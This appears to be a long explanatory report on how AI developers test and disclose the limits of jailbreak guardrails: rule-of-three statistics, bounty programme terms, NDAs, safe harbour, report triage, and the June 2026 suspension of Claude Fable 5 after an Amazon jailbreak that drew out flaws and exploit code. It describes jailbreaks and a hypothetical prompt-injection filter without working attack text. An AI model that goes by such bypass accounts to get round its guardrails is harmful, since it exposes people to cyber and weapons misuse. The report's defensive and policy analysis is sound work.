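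Real guardrails can do much better than the invented one, at least on narrow subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system ran in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and flagged 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million, including both correct flags and false alarms. That rate would be a poor guide to a cybersecurity classifier with a wide safety margin, because programmers often ask about security flaws, while few ordinary users ask about anything close to a nerve agent.

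### What a clean test result can show

No prompt injection succeeded in the 129 scenarios Anthropic used to test Opus 5 in the browser, The Decoder reported in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The true success rate could still be above zero, and a simple method can estimate how far above.

If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials with no failures, a result statisticians call the rule of three. For 129 scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%, or one in 43. To lower it to 0.1%, Anthropic would need about 3,000 scenarios with no failures.

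The rule requires independent trials that resemble the cases to come, so it works well for a factory testing light bulbs. Attackers break both conditions because they learn from each blocked attempt, change their approach and tell other people what worked. Someone who succeeds after 10,000 failures can reuse the successful prompt, so the low success rate during the search no longer describes the risk.

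Cunningham and colleagues, for example, tested their guardrail by inviting people to find one technique that would draw out answers to eight questions about weapons. An answer counted if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer did. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, nobody found a technique that worked on all eight questions, but one participant found a technique that worked on more than five after 30 hours.

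The 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak don't show how likely an attacker is to succeed. The rule of three would give an upper bound of about one in 66,000, but it assumes independent attempts, and these were far from independent because people were refining their own earlier ones. The next attacker may also be more skilled than anyone who took part.

The paper also contains an example of the rule failing. In the same kind of bounty, 569,000 attempts on an earlier version of the system produced no technique that worked on every question. The rule would put the bound at about one in 190,000. But experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

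Cunningham and colleagues report that no universal jailbreak defeated the final system, meaning none that worked on all eight questions. But a footnote in the same paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a subject. The single technique that worked on more than five of the eight would arguably qualify under that definition, so a limitation statement should define "universal" beside the number. This doesn't make the result unimpressive, since the older system that Anthropic tested for comparison had nearly four times as many serious failures per attempt.

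Government testers have had more success than bounty participants. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. AISI compared the effort needed to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The first took an expert ten minutes with a publicly known technique, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

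AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak of its cybersecurity guardrails after six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that the jailbreak drew out prohibited content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model worked as an agent. OpenAI then updated its guardrails several times, but The Decoder reported that AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. A limitation statement for GPT-5.5 should mention both the jailbreak and that AISI could not verify the final guardrails.

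AISI's six hours and Anthropic's 1,736 hours are compatible because the guardrails belonged to different companies and covered different subjects, and the testers differed too. AISI says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards for its evaluations. Someone without that help would probably need longer. A deployer can adjust a reported time for this only if the developer states who the testers were and what they knew.

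A deployer also cannot judge a guardrail by how capable the model is. AISI compared models' scores on a hard science test with how well the models resisted attacks in a public competition. It found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences in resistance mostly to how much effort each company puts into its defences.

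### What "over 99% of cases" covers

Before Fable 5 was suspended, researchers at Amazon bypassed its guardrails and got it to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier in response. *Redeploying Fable 5* states that the classifier blocks the specific technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases.

The 99% figure covers only attempts that use the reported technique. It would be the same whether the classifier stopped all other techniques or none. Anthropic doesn't claim otherwise, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the figure for the strength of the whole guardrail.

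A guardrail's average block rate across several techniques can overstate how well it stops an attacker who chooses the most effective one. Suppose an attacker knows three techniques, and a guardrail blocks them 99%, 95% and 60% of the time. The average is about 85%, but the attacker will use the third and get through on 40% of tries. The lowest block rate is the most useful one to publish, along with how many techniques the testers tried and whether they could revise a technique after it was blocked.

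The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic disclosed this beside the 99% figure but gave no rate. A programmer choosing between models would probably care more about that rate than about the 99%.

"No universal jailbreaks" is a similarly narrow claim. Anthropic announced that its pre-launch tests of Fable 5 had found none, but CyberScoop pointed out that the company did not say in the announcement whether testers had found partial ones. SC Media reported from the system card that they had found two that worked on particular tasks, in a public bounty with about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. That is a respectable result, and Anthropic could have included it in the announcement with little harm to its reputation.

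Anthropic was more forthcoming about the limits of its automated test. An attacking program succeeded against Fable 5 in 5.4% of cases, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. The company added that the tasks were mostly simple and didn't represent real attacks, and that it had not seen successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced some of the tasks and upgraded the program that grades the results. It also reran the updated test on Fable 5, so the new results for the two models can be compared with each other, but not with the earlier 5.4%.

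The Fable 5.1 system card also shows why a perfect score on fixed examples is not enough. The model's classifiers flagged the harmful requests in Anthropic's coverage test so completely that the test can no longer measure improvement. A contractor, Trajectory Labs, then spent about 74 hours attacking the same guardrails. Its testers never got a working attack from Fable 5.1 alone, but in four sessions they got one, only after a less capable model had supplied the critical part. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. That may be right, but the account is still useful because deployers can see what the perfect score left out.

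### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose the maker of the email filter has published this warning: "Our filter may not detect all malicious content. Please use it responsibly." The maker could replace it with the following warning, which uses invented numbers.

> This filter looks for instructions hidden in the text of incoming emails that would make an agent send files outside your company. It does not check attachments, images or calendar invitations. We tested version 2.3 in September 2026. Four outside testers spent 60 hours attacking it. They could see which emails it blocked, and had up to 15 tries at each of 200 scenarios, of which they succeeded in 12. The filter also blocked 30 of 10,000 ordinary business emails. We assume that your agent needs a person's approval before it sends a file to a new address. If it doesn't, we recommend keeping confidential folders out of its reach, because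 an attack that passes the filter can copy anything the agent can open.

With this information, an administrator can set the agent to ignore attachments until another tool has checked them, switch on the approval step, and move payroll to a folder the agent can't open. A company that receives 5,000 emails a day can expect the filter to hold back about 15 legitimate ones, and can assign somebody to release them.

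The statement leaves out the wording of the 12 successful emails, what they had in common and the score at which the filter blocks a message. Those details would be valuable to an attacker and of little use to the administrator. The line about attachments helps attackers slightly, but they could discover the gap by sending one test email. The administrator has no reason to run that test and, without the line, would assume that the filter covers attachments.

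Sometimes the same detail would help both the deployer and an attacker. If all 12 successful emails shared an unusual feature, the deployer could block emails with that feature, but publishing it would come close to publishing the attack. The maker can often describe the remedy without the cause, for example by advising deployers to hold all emails from new senders for review. This precaution is cruder and delays some legitimate mail, but it is much more useful to deployers than advice to use the filter responsibly.

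The documentation for a guardrail that deployers download and run themselves needs a longer list of assumptions. AISI notes that anyone with a copy of an open-weight model (one with public parameters) can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off separate classifiers. The developer can't repair copies that other people host. The maker of an open guardrail should therefore state that its test results apply only to an unmodified copy of the tested version, and tell deployers where to find new versions. A company that runs its guardrail on its own servers should tell deployers when an update changes the guardrail's behaviour.

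### The duty in the EU AI Act

Some of these disclosures will become compulsory in the European Union. Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to come with instructions that tell deployers the system's capabilities and limitations. The instructions must include the system's intended purpose, its tested level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. They must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. A known way to bypass a guardrail would often seem to fit one of these descriptions, though the article doesn't require instructions for reproducing it.

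The duty does not apply yet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed its obligations for high-risk systems. The obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as education and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

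Many agents will fall outside Article 13. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered from December 2027, but the agent that files supplier invoices probably never would be. They also argue that disclosure duties don't solve the problem of responsibility being spread across several companies. The firm selling the hiring agent may have bought its model from one company and its filter from another, and it can only pass on the limitations those companies have told it about.

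## Inviting outsiders to attack a guardrail and report what they find

The maker of a guardrail can publish only the limits it knows about, and outsiders find many of them. Anthropic's security bounty can pay $100 for a report that leads the company to describe a risk in its documentation. Inviting people to attack the guardrail itself takes more preparation, because the maker has to decide who may try, what they may ask the model for and what they may say about it afterwards.

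In September 2025 Kate S of the NCSC and Robert Kirk of AISI published joint guidance on such programmes, the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, reports their main condition for starting one. A developer should already have mature security management and a working disclosure process, or it may mishandle the bypasses that people report. Infosecurity Magazine lists three further principles:

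- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what success looks like.
- Review the guardrail internally first, and deal with the weaknesses that turn up.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example with unique IDs and tools for copying and sharing.

A company that skips the internal review will pay outsiders for flaws its own staff could have found in an afternoon, and many of those outsiders will report the same flaws. Anthropic handles known weaknesses sensibly in its security bounty. It tells researchers that it is reworking the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding agent, and will probably close reports of ways around them as duplicates.

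Kate S and Kirk also warn that sorting reports can be expensive, and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Their advice draws on NCSC research and on AISI's experience judging a public contest where people attacked agents. They had few permanent programmes to learn from, and they left open how public a programme should be and what it should offer participants.

### Three designs

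These programmes are recent. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that in August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic was then starting to test an invitation-only one with HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies.

OpenAI followed a year later with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a contest to get its ChatGPT agent to give dangerous biological and chemical answers. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July that it had turned its contests into an ongoing private programme. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of a similar invitation-only programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the published terms mention only biological questions. In the summer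 of 2026, Anthropic also opened a very different programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks.

| | OpenAI biology, July 2025 | OpenAI biology, from July 2026 | Anthropic biology | Anthropic cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Invited researchers and accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Top reward | $25,000 | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
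| Duration | One contest | Ongoing | Ongoing | No end date announced |
| Target | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.6 and later leading models | Anthropic's most advanced model, with its classifiers | Claude Fable 5 |
| What counts as success | One prompt that gets answers to all ten questions | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | A universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to Anthropic's questions | A jailbreak that unlocks harmful cyber help |
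| What researchers can publish | Nothing about their findings | Nothing about their findings | Only that the programme exists and that they belong to it, unless Anthropic consents | Their findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic |
| Whether they can warn other vendors | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the source for the cyber programme's terms, say it is unpaid. *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework* (2026), a post on the Spanish security blog El lado del mal, calls the programme a bug bounty and describes HackerOne as a place where researchers earn rewards. The post gives no amount for this programme, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave's more specific account is probably right.

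### Whom to invite and whether to pay them

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explained that the company kept an earlier bounty invite-only so that it could give participants timely feedback. Biology bounties have a further reason to restrict access, because the test questions are themselves sensitive. A list of the questions whose answers would most help someone make a weapon should not be shared with just anyone.

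Choosing testers by application favours people who already have credentials. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and in 2025 it also asked for a 150-word plan. A talented amateur may have little to put on that form, even though amateurs do well at jailbreaking.

A company that invites participants therefore still needs a way for everyone else to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to safely report a jailbreak concerning weapons of mass destruction. This is slightly too strong in Anthropic's case. In May 2025 the company said it would accept outside reports of universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, and the May 2026 terms of its security bounty give an email address for jailbreaks. However, an email address offers much less than a programme, because the researcher gets no agreed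 test, no payment and no clear promise of legal protection.

Payment raises different problems, because most participants in a contest earn nothing. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a contest in which 339 people held more than 300,000 chats with a guarded model, trying to get past eight levels of questions. Anthropic paid $55,000, or about $160 per participant, but all of it went to four teams. One of those teams passed every level with a single universal jailbreak, and another did so with one that HackerOne calls borderline.

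Offering a prize for breaking a guardrail is a cheap way for its maker to test it. Researchers can't count on being paid, though skilled ones have a better chance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Anthropic's earlier argument that without well-paid, legitimate channels, someone with a valuable jailbreak may be tempted to sell it to criminals. A $50,000 prize won't outbid every buyer, but it gives an honest researcher a reason to spend weeks on the problem.

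The unpaid cyber programme lets researchers publish their findings and take credit for them, while the two paid programmes require silence. A company can both pay researchers and support their right to publish, as Anthropic does in its security bounty for ordinary software flaws.

### Contests and permanent programmes

OpenAI's early bounties each covered a single model. After the ChatGPT agent contest, the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same kind of ten-question challenge for GPT-5 in September 2025. The next, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened in April 2026 with five questions.

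A contest is easier to staff, because the company knows when the reports will come. Its results are also easier to interpret, because everyone attacks the same version of the guardrail under the same rules. But people also find jailbreaks outside the contest, and companies change their guardrails after it ends. A new classifier may close one gap but open another, which outsiders are no longer invited to look for.

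Barton-Cooper and Gleave want programmes to run all year and cover many kinds of harm. OpenAI and Anthropic now both run year-round programmes for biology. Broader coverage is further off. For example, a universal jailbreak for nerve agents may not qualify under either company's current biology programme.

Contests can be hard to compare. Cutting the number of questions from ten to five makes a contest much easier to win when a single prompt has to get all of them right. A technique that works on each question 90% of the time, independently, would clear ten questions in one pass about 35% of the time (0.9^10) and five questions about 59% of the time (0.9^5). OpenAI offset some of this in 2026 by requiring that the prompt also avoid triggering its moderation system, and the questions may have been harder. A company that reports how many people won its bounty should also say how many questions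 they faced.

### What participants may test

The biology bounties are for universal jailbreaks, but narrow ones can still be dangerous. A technique that works on only one question may be all an attacker needs, if the answer provides the step they were stuck on. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial successes, but this is at its discretion, so researchers can't count on it.

The cyber programme is broader. Anthropic invites reports of any potential cyber jailbreak of Fable 5, whether or not it is universal. The programme excludes techniques that only reveal the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), because Anthropic publishes its own system prompts.

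Testing a guardrail that blocks dangerous knowledge also conflicts with a rule that security researchers usually follow. Anthropic's security bounty, for example, requires researchers to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, so someone who gets one payroll file out of a server should stop there. But one answer can't prove that a jailbreak is universal. The participant has to draw out detailed answers to every test question, and ends up with a file of dangerous information that should not be on a home computer.

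The NCSC and AISI's advice about unique IDs can help keep dangerous answers, such as a description of a pathogen, out of email. If each test conversation has an ID, the participant can send the company only the ID, and staff can use it to read the conversation on the company's own systems and rerun the prompt.

Participants also need accounts that the company won't mistake for an attacker's. A person testing a biology guardrail sends the same requests that the company's monitoring staff look for. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its latest model and classifiers, which they may use only for authorised testing. Someone who tests from an ordinary account may lose it before finishing the report.

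### The dispute over confidentiality

Everyone who joins either company's biology programme signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI's covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's programme need the company's express consent to disclose any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. They also may not reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers or the names of other participants. But Anthropic may use, share and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them.

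Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to these agreements mainly because, unlike an ordinary embargo, they have no end date. Researchers may have to stay silent permanently. The public and policymakers then learn how often guardrails fail, and how fast companies repair them, only if the companies choose to disclose it. The agreements also leave it unclear whether someone who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may warn the other companies.

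The problem predates AI bounties. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who found that NDAs had begun to erode disclosure norms in ordinary software bounties. They also quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, wondering why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, possibly for no pay. They report similar complaints about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty on Hacker News, a technology forum, where one user with relevant interests wrote that an NDA was "a lot to ask". A few forum comments can't establish how many good researchers NDAs keep away, and companies can't easily measure it either.

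There is a serious case for keeping jailbreaks secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept part of it, agreeing that nobody should publish a working jailbreak in a dangerous field before the developer has had time to respond. The case also covers jailbreaks the developer has already blocked. Blocking one technique often leaves similar ones working, so an old jailbreak can be a good starting point for finding a new one. The technique may also still work on a rival's model, or on an open-weight model that nobody can recall. And a leaked answer about how to make a pathogen more dangerous remains correct even if the developer adds more classifiers later.

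These are good reasons to keep prompts and answers secret for a long time, perhaps permanently, but much weaker ones for hiding that a jailbreak existed, when the researcher reported it and how long the company took to fix it. An attacker gains almost nothing from those facts, since AISI has already said publicly that it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's middle course follows roughly this line. They would let an NDA cover harmful outputs and full prompts, but allow researchers to describe their work at a high level once the company has fixed the jailbreak or a reasonable period has passed. They would also add exceptions for telling governments and for reporting to other affected developers. Under such an agreement, a researcher might publish something like this invented example:

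> In March I reported a jailbreak of the company's newest model. One prompt got the model to answer all five of the company's biological test questions in detail. The company confirmed my report after four days, and after 41 days it told me it had blocked the technique. I tried the same prompt in June and it failed.

A policymaker could learn from this that the guardrail had a serious gap for about six weeks after the report, but an attacker would still have to find a jailbreak from scratch.

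The proposal is less clear about descriptions that are more detailed than this one but don't give the full prompt. Naming the type of trick would interest other researchers, and is often what makes a finding worth publishing, but it would also save an attacker time. For biology, it seems reasonable to let the company object to naming it and have someone independent settle the dispute. Otherwise, either side could interpret "high level" to suit itself.

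The proposal would also let researchers publish after a set period even if the company had fixed nothing. A high-level notice that a guardrail is still vulnerable would probably attract some attackers. But without a deadline, the company could delay publication by not finishing the repair, as software researchers complained about CERT in the 1990s.

The exception for other developers should be the easiest for companies to accept. Rivals' safety teams have as much reason as anyone to keep a working jailbreak secret, and Anthropic already lets researchers in its cyber programme and its security bounty report similar flaws elsewhere. Until the biology agreements change, a researcher who suspects a technique works on other models should ask for written permission to warn those models' developers, preferably before submitting the report.

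Both authors also have a stake, because looser agreements would leave them freer to publish their own findings. They quote Anthropic's terms accurately, and their argument about other vendors is persuasive regardless of that stake. Their view that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public is harder to check, because most of the relevant evidence is under NDA.

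They also argue that Anthropic has open terms for cyber and closed ones for biology because of outside pressure, not because one risk is more severe. The timing gives this some support, since the US government restricted Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 and Anthropic announced the cyber programme on 30 June. But Anthropic had begun to relax its confidentiality rules in cybersecurity before that. Quartz (2026) reported in May that organisations using Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws could now share their findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, subject to responsible disclosure. The risks also differ, because software makers can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds much faster than anyone can protect people against a new pathogen. Pressure may explain when Anthropic opened the programme, but the difference in risk probably explains some of the difference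 in terms.

### Safe harbour

A researcher who attacks a guardrail without an invitation usually breaks the developer's rules, because usage policies forbid asking for harmful content and the test consists of such requests. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, note that a broad reading of bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can also deter people from looking for flaws. For example, a researcher who uses a short script to run a prompt 100 times, so that they can report an accurate success rate, could be breaking the ban on automatic data collection.

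*Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for safe harbour as part of broad disclosure programmes for AI flaws. Its 34 authors come from software security, machine learning, law, social science and policy. Under this proposal, the developer first publishes rules of engagement setting out what testers may and may not do. It then commits not to take legal action against a researcher without evidence that the researcher broke those rules. Longpre and Appel add that the group has written legal language for developers to adopt, and that the programmes should cover safety flaws as well as security ones.

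In the safe harbour clause of its security bounty, Anthropic promises not to pursue legal action over research that follows its policy, but it decides "in our sole determination" whether the researcher made a good-faith effort. That discretion can weaken the protection, especially for a researcher whose finding embarrasses the company. Longpre and Appel's version would require the company to have evidence of a broken rule.

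The clause also covers only legal action. It doesn't protect the researcher's account from suspension, which is a much more likely response than a lawsuit to a stream of dangerous requests. No such clause could bind a prosecutor, or another company whose system the researcher touched along the way.

The same policy puts jailbreaks out of scope, which is its most serious gap for guardrail research. It invites researchers to report jailbreaks by email, but doesn't specify whether safe harbour covers the testing that produced them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that this gap is common, so the high share of AI vendors with safe harbour clauses is a poor measure of how many protect people who test guardrails. A developer could fix this by adding one sentence, stating that safe harbour covers good-faith guardrail testing from the researcher's own account and that the developer won't suspend the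 account for such testing if the researcher registers it first.

Registration can deter some researchers who want to stay anonymous. Longpre and Appel recommend that developers let people report flaws anonymously and still correspond with staff while the flaw is being fixed. An ordinary email address does not support this well. A developer can accept reports this way and still limit its question sets and test accounts to people it has vetted.

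### Unanswered reports and opaque grades

The published terms of the two biology programmes set no deadline for a reply. Under its security bounty, Anthropic commits to acknowledging a report within three business days and making its best efforts to keep the researcher informed. For serious jailbreaks, Anthropic has said it is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and will begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

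A company can meet an acknowledgement deadline with an automated reply, which is all Barton-Cooper received from xAI. Companies would help researchers more by promising a date by which a person will say whether the report is valid, and by naming a second contact in case that date passes. A researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether the company is fixing the problem, has rejected the report or never opened it, and some researchers will eventually publish just to get an answer.

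Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be one reason developers ignore jailbreak reports. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's record of its models' risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence, which gives the developer a reason not to create one. As evidence that companies worry about liability, they point to OpenAI's testimony in April 2026 for a bill to limit it. OpenAI later withdrew its support. The testimony shows that the worry is real, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report because of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention understaffing and disorganisation as possible causes. Ignoring reports also seems a poor legal strategy, since the researcher can produce the email in court.

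Researchers who do get a reply may not understand how the developer graded their finding. Anthropic pays for biology jailbreaks on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and it decides at its sole discretion what qualifies. Gleave says that developers dispute the severity of findings even from his organisation, which has contacts at many of them, and that they set the timetable for repairs by themselves. Low grades make it easier for developers to announce that their guardrails survived outside testing, as they like to do.

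A fixed set of questions removes some of this discretion, but someone still has to judge whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish a rubric that an outside expert could apply, and to allow appeals to an independent expert. If the company overruled that expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published totals. Anthropic has taken a first step for cyber jailbreaks by publishing a draft severity scale. A biology rubric needs care, because describing precisely what makes an answer useful to a weapon maker partly explains how to make the weapon. A company could publish the general criteria and show the full rubric only to participants and the appeal expert.

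### Too many reports

If anyone can submit reports to a programme, some people may paste in a chatbot's output and hope for a reward. A language model can write a plausible vulnerability report in seconds, with a severity rating and suggested fix, but staff may need hours to discover that the flaw doesn't exist.

An open programme can quickly receive more reports than its staff can handle. If it receives 400 a month and each takes two hours to check, that is 800 hours of work, or about five full-time jobs. If only 20 of the reports are genuine, staff would spend 95% of their time on worthless ones, while the genuine ones waited in the same queue.

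Anthropic's security bounty deals with this by requiring researchers to validate every flaw and supply a working demonstration. Reports that Anthropic can't reproduce earn nothing. The company may close theoretical or mistaken reports generated by automated scanners or AI. This rule doesn't forbid researchers from using AI, and it shouldn't, since models have become very good at finding real flaws.

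The same approach needs some adjustment for guardrails, because a real bypass may fail when staff try it. Longpre and colleagues recommend a standard report form, and Longpre and Appel explain that it asks for the system, the time of the test, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For flaws in a model's output, they also want to know how often the flaw appears. A program could then rerun each prompt 20 times and move reports with working prompts to the front of the queue. This would miss some bypasses that rarely work, so staff should still review the failed reports that describe severe harm, but they could do so after the others.

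People who send reports can help as well. Anthropic uses its own models to find large numbers of software flaws, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* explains how the company tries not to overwhelm the volunteers who maintain the affected software. A human security researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic sends it. The company labels flaws that AI discovered, includes a possible patch when it has one, and agrees with a project on a manageable pace before sending a large batch. It makes an exception for flaws that attackers are already using.

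Researchers who use automated tools to find jailbreaks could adopt similar habits. If a tool produces 100 variations of one trick, the researcher should send a single report that explains the trick, gives two or three examples with their success rates, and offers the rest on request. Anthropic's security bounty pays only one reward for several flaws with the same underlying cause anyway.

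## Rating how serious a bypass is

A company that has confirmed a bypass must then decide how urgently to deal with it. For an ordinary software flaw, it can start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. AI companies had no agreed equivalent for jailbreaks in June 2026, when Anthropic and the US government disagreed about a single jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. The model was offline for nearly three weeks as a result.

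### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, the same model with fewer guardrails. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report on the Fable 5 bypass, which had revealed several software flaws and produced code to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the problem.

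Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, placing both models under export controls. The controls barred access from abroad and by foreign nationals in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Freifeld, who saw the letter for Reuters, reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that the models could reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

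Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

Over the next two weeks Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes the announcement, in which Lutnick cited his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

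### Where the accounts differ

The two sides disagree about what happened that Friday. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that the administration had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks described the export controls as a reluctant step. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* cites a Politico report in which a senior official said the White House had spent hours "begging" the company to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

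Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that night, doesn't mention any such request. It describes the government's evidence as verbal and the jailbreak as narrow. Anthropic had also reviewed a report it believed was behind the order. The company said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It argued that no leading developer could release a new model if governments recalled models over findings like this.

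On June 12, Anthropic said only that the model had identified vulnerabilities, but on June 30 it added that the model had also written code to exploit one. Anthropic's list of what Fable 5 should refuse puts writing attack code in the high-risk category, not in the safety margin. The company still called the jailbreak minor because every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. That is a reasonable argument about how much the code would help an attacker, but the guardrail let through something it was meant to stop.

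The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a third account, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), while Fable 5 was still offline. The paper agrees with the government that Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. It treats the severity as unresolved and blames the outcome on the lack of an established process. It also says researchers at several other companies had jailbroken the model, whereas Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. Axios reports the other companies' calls, but not that each had found a jailbreak of its own.

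Part of the dispute was about what to rate. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) cites an official who described the finding as a jailbreak of Mythos, the more dangerous version. Another official told the outlet that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. If officials believed that only a guardrail kept Mythos from the public, an easy bypass would alarm them whatever it had produced so far. Anthropic instead rated what the bypass had produced. An easy bypass is some evidence that worse ones exist, but there is no public sign that Amazon's technique unlocked abilities unique to Mythos.

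The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* tied the order to a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos, which would fit the warning in Lutnick's letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not publish the order when it took effect. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that such decisions need clear rules and consistent standards, and questioned whether security concerns alone had driven this one.

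### Who has checked the finding

The best-documented outside review came from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security. Anthropic gave her Amazon's report, and she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the model had given the kind of help that defenders need from every AI model. Kahn (2026), writing for Fortune, reported that she found the jailbreak easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Her opinion carries some weight because she had read the evidence and acknowledged that the guardrail had failed. But Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and reviewing a report is a weaker check than rerunning the tests.

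The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the guardrails from before and after the new classifier. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers agree both are extraordinarily strong. This judgement, relayed by the guardrails' maker, is about the guardrails in general and doesn't settle how serious Amazon's finding was. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says CAISI verified the new classifier's 99% block rate, but Anthropic's post doesn't claim this.

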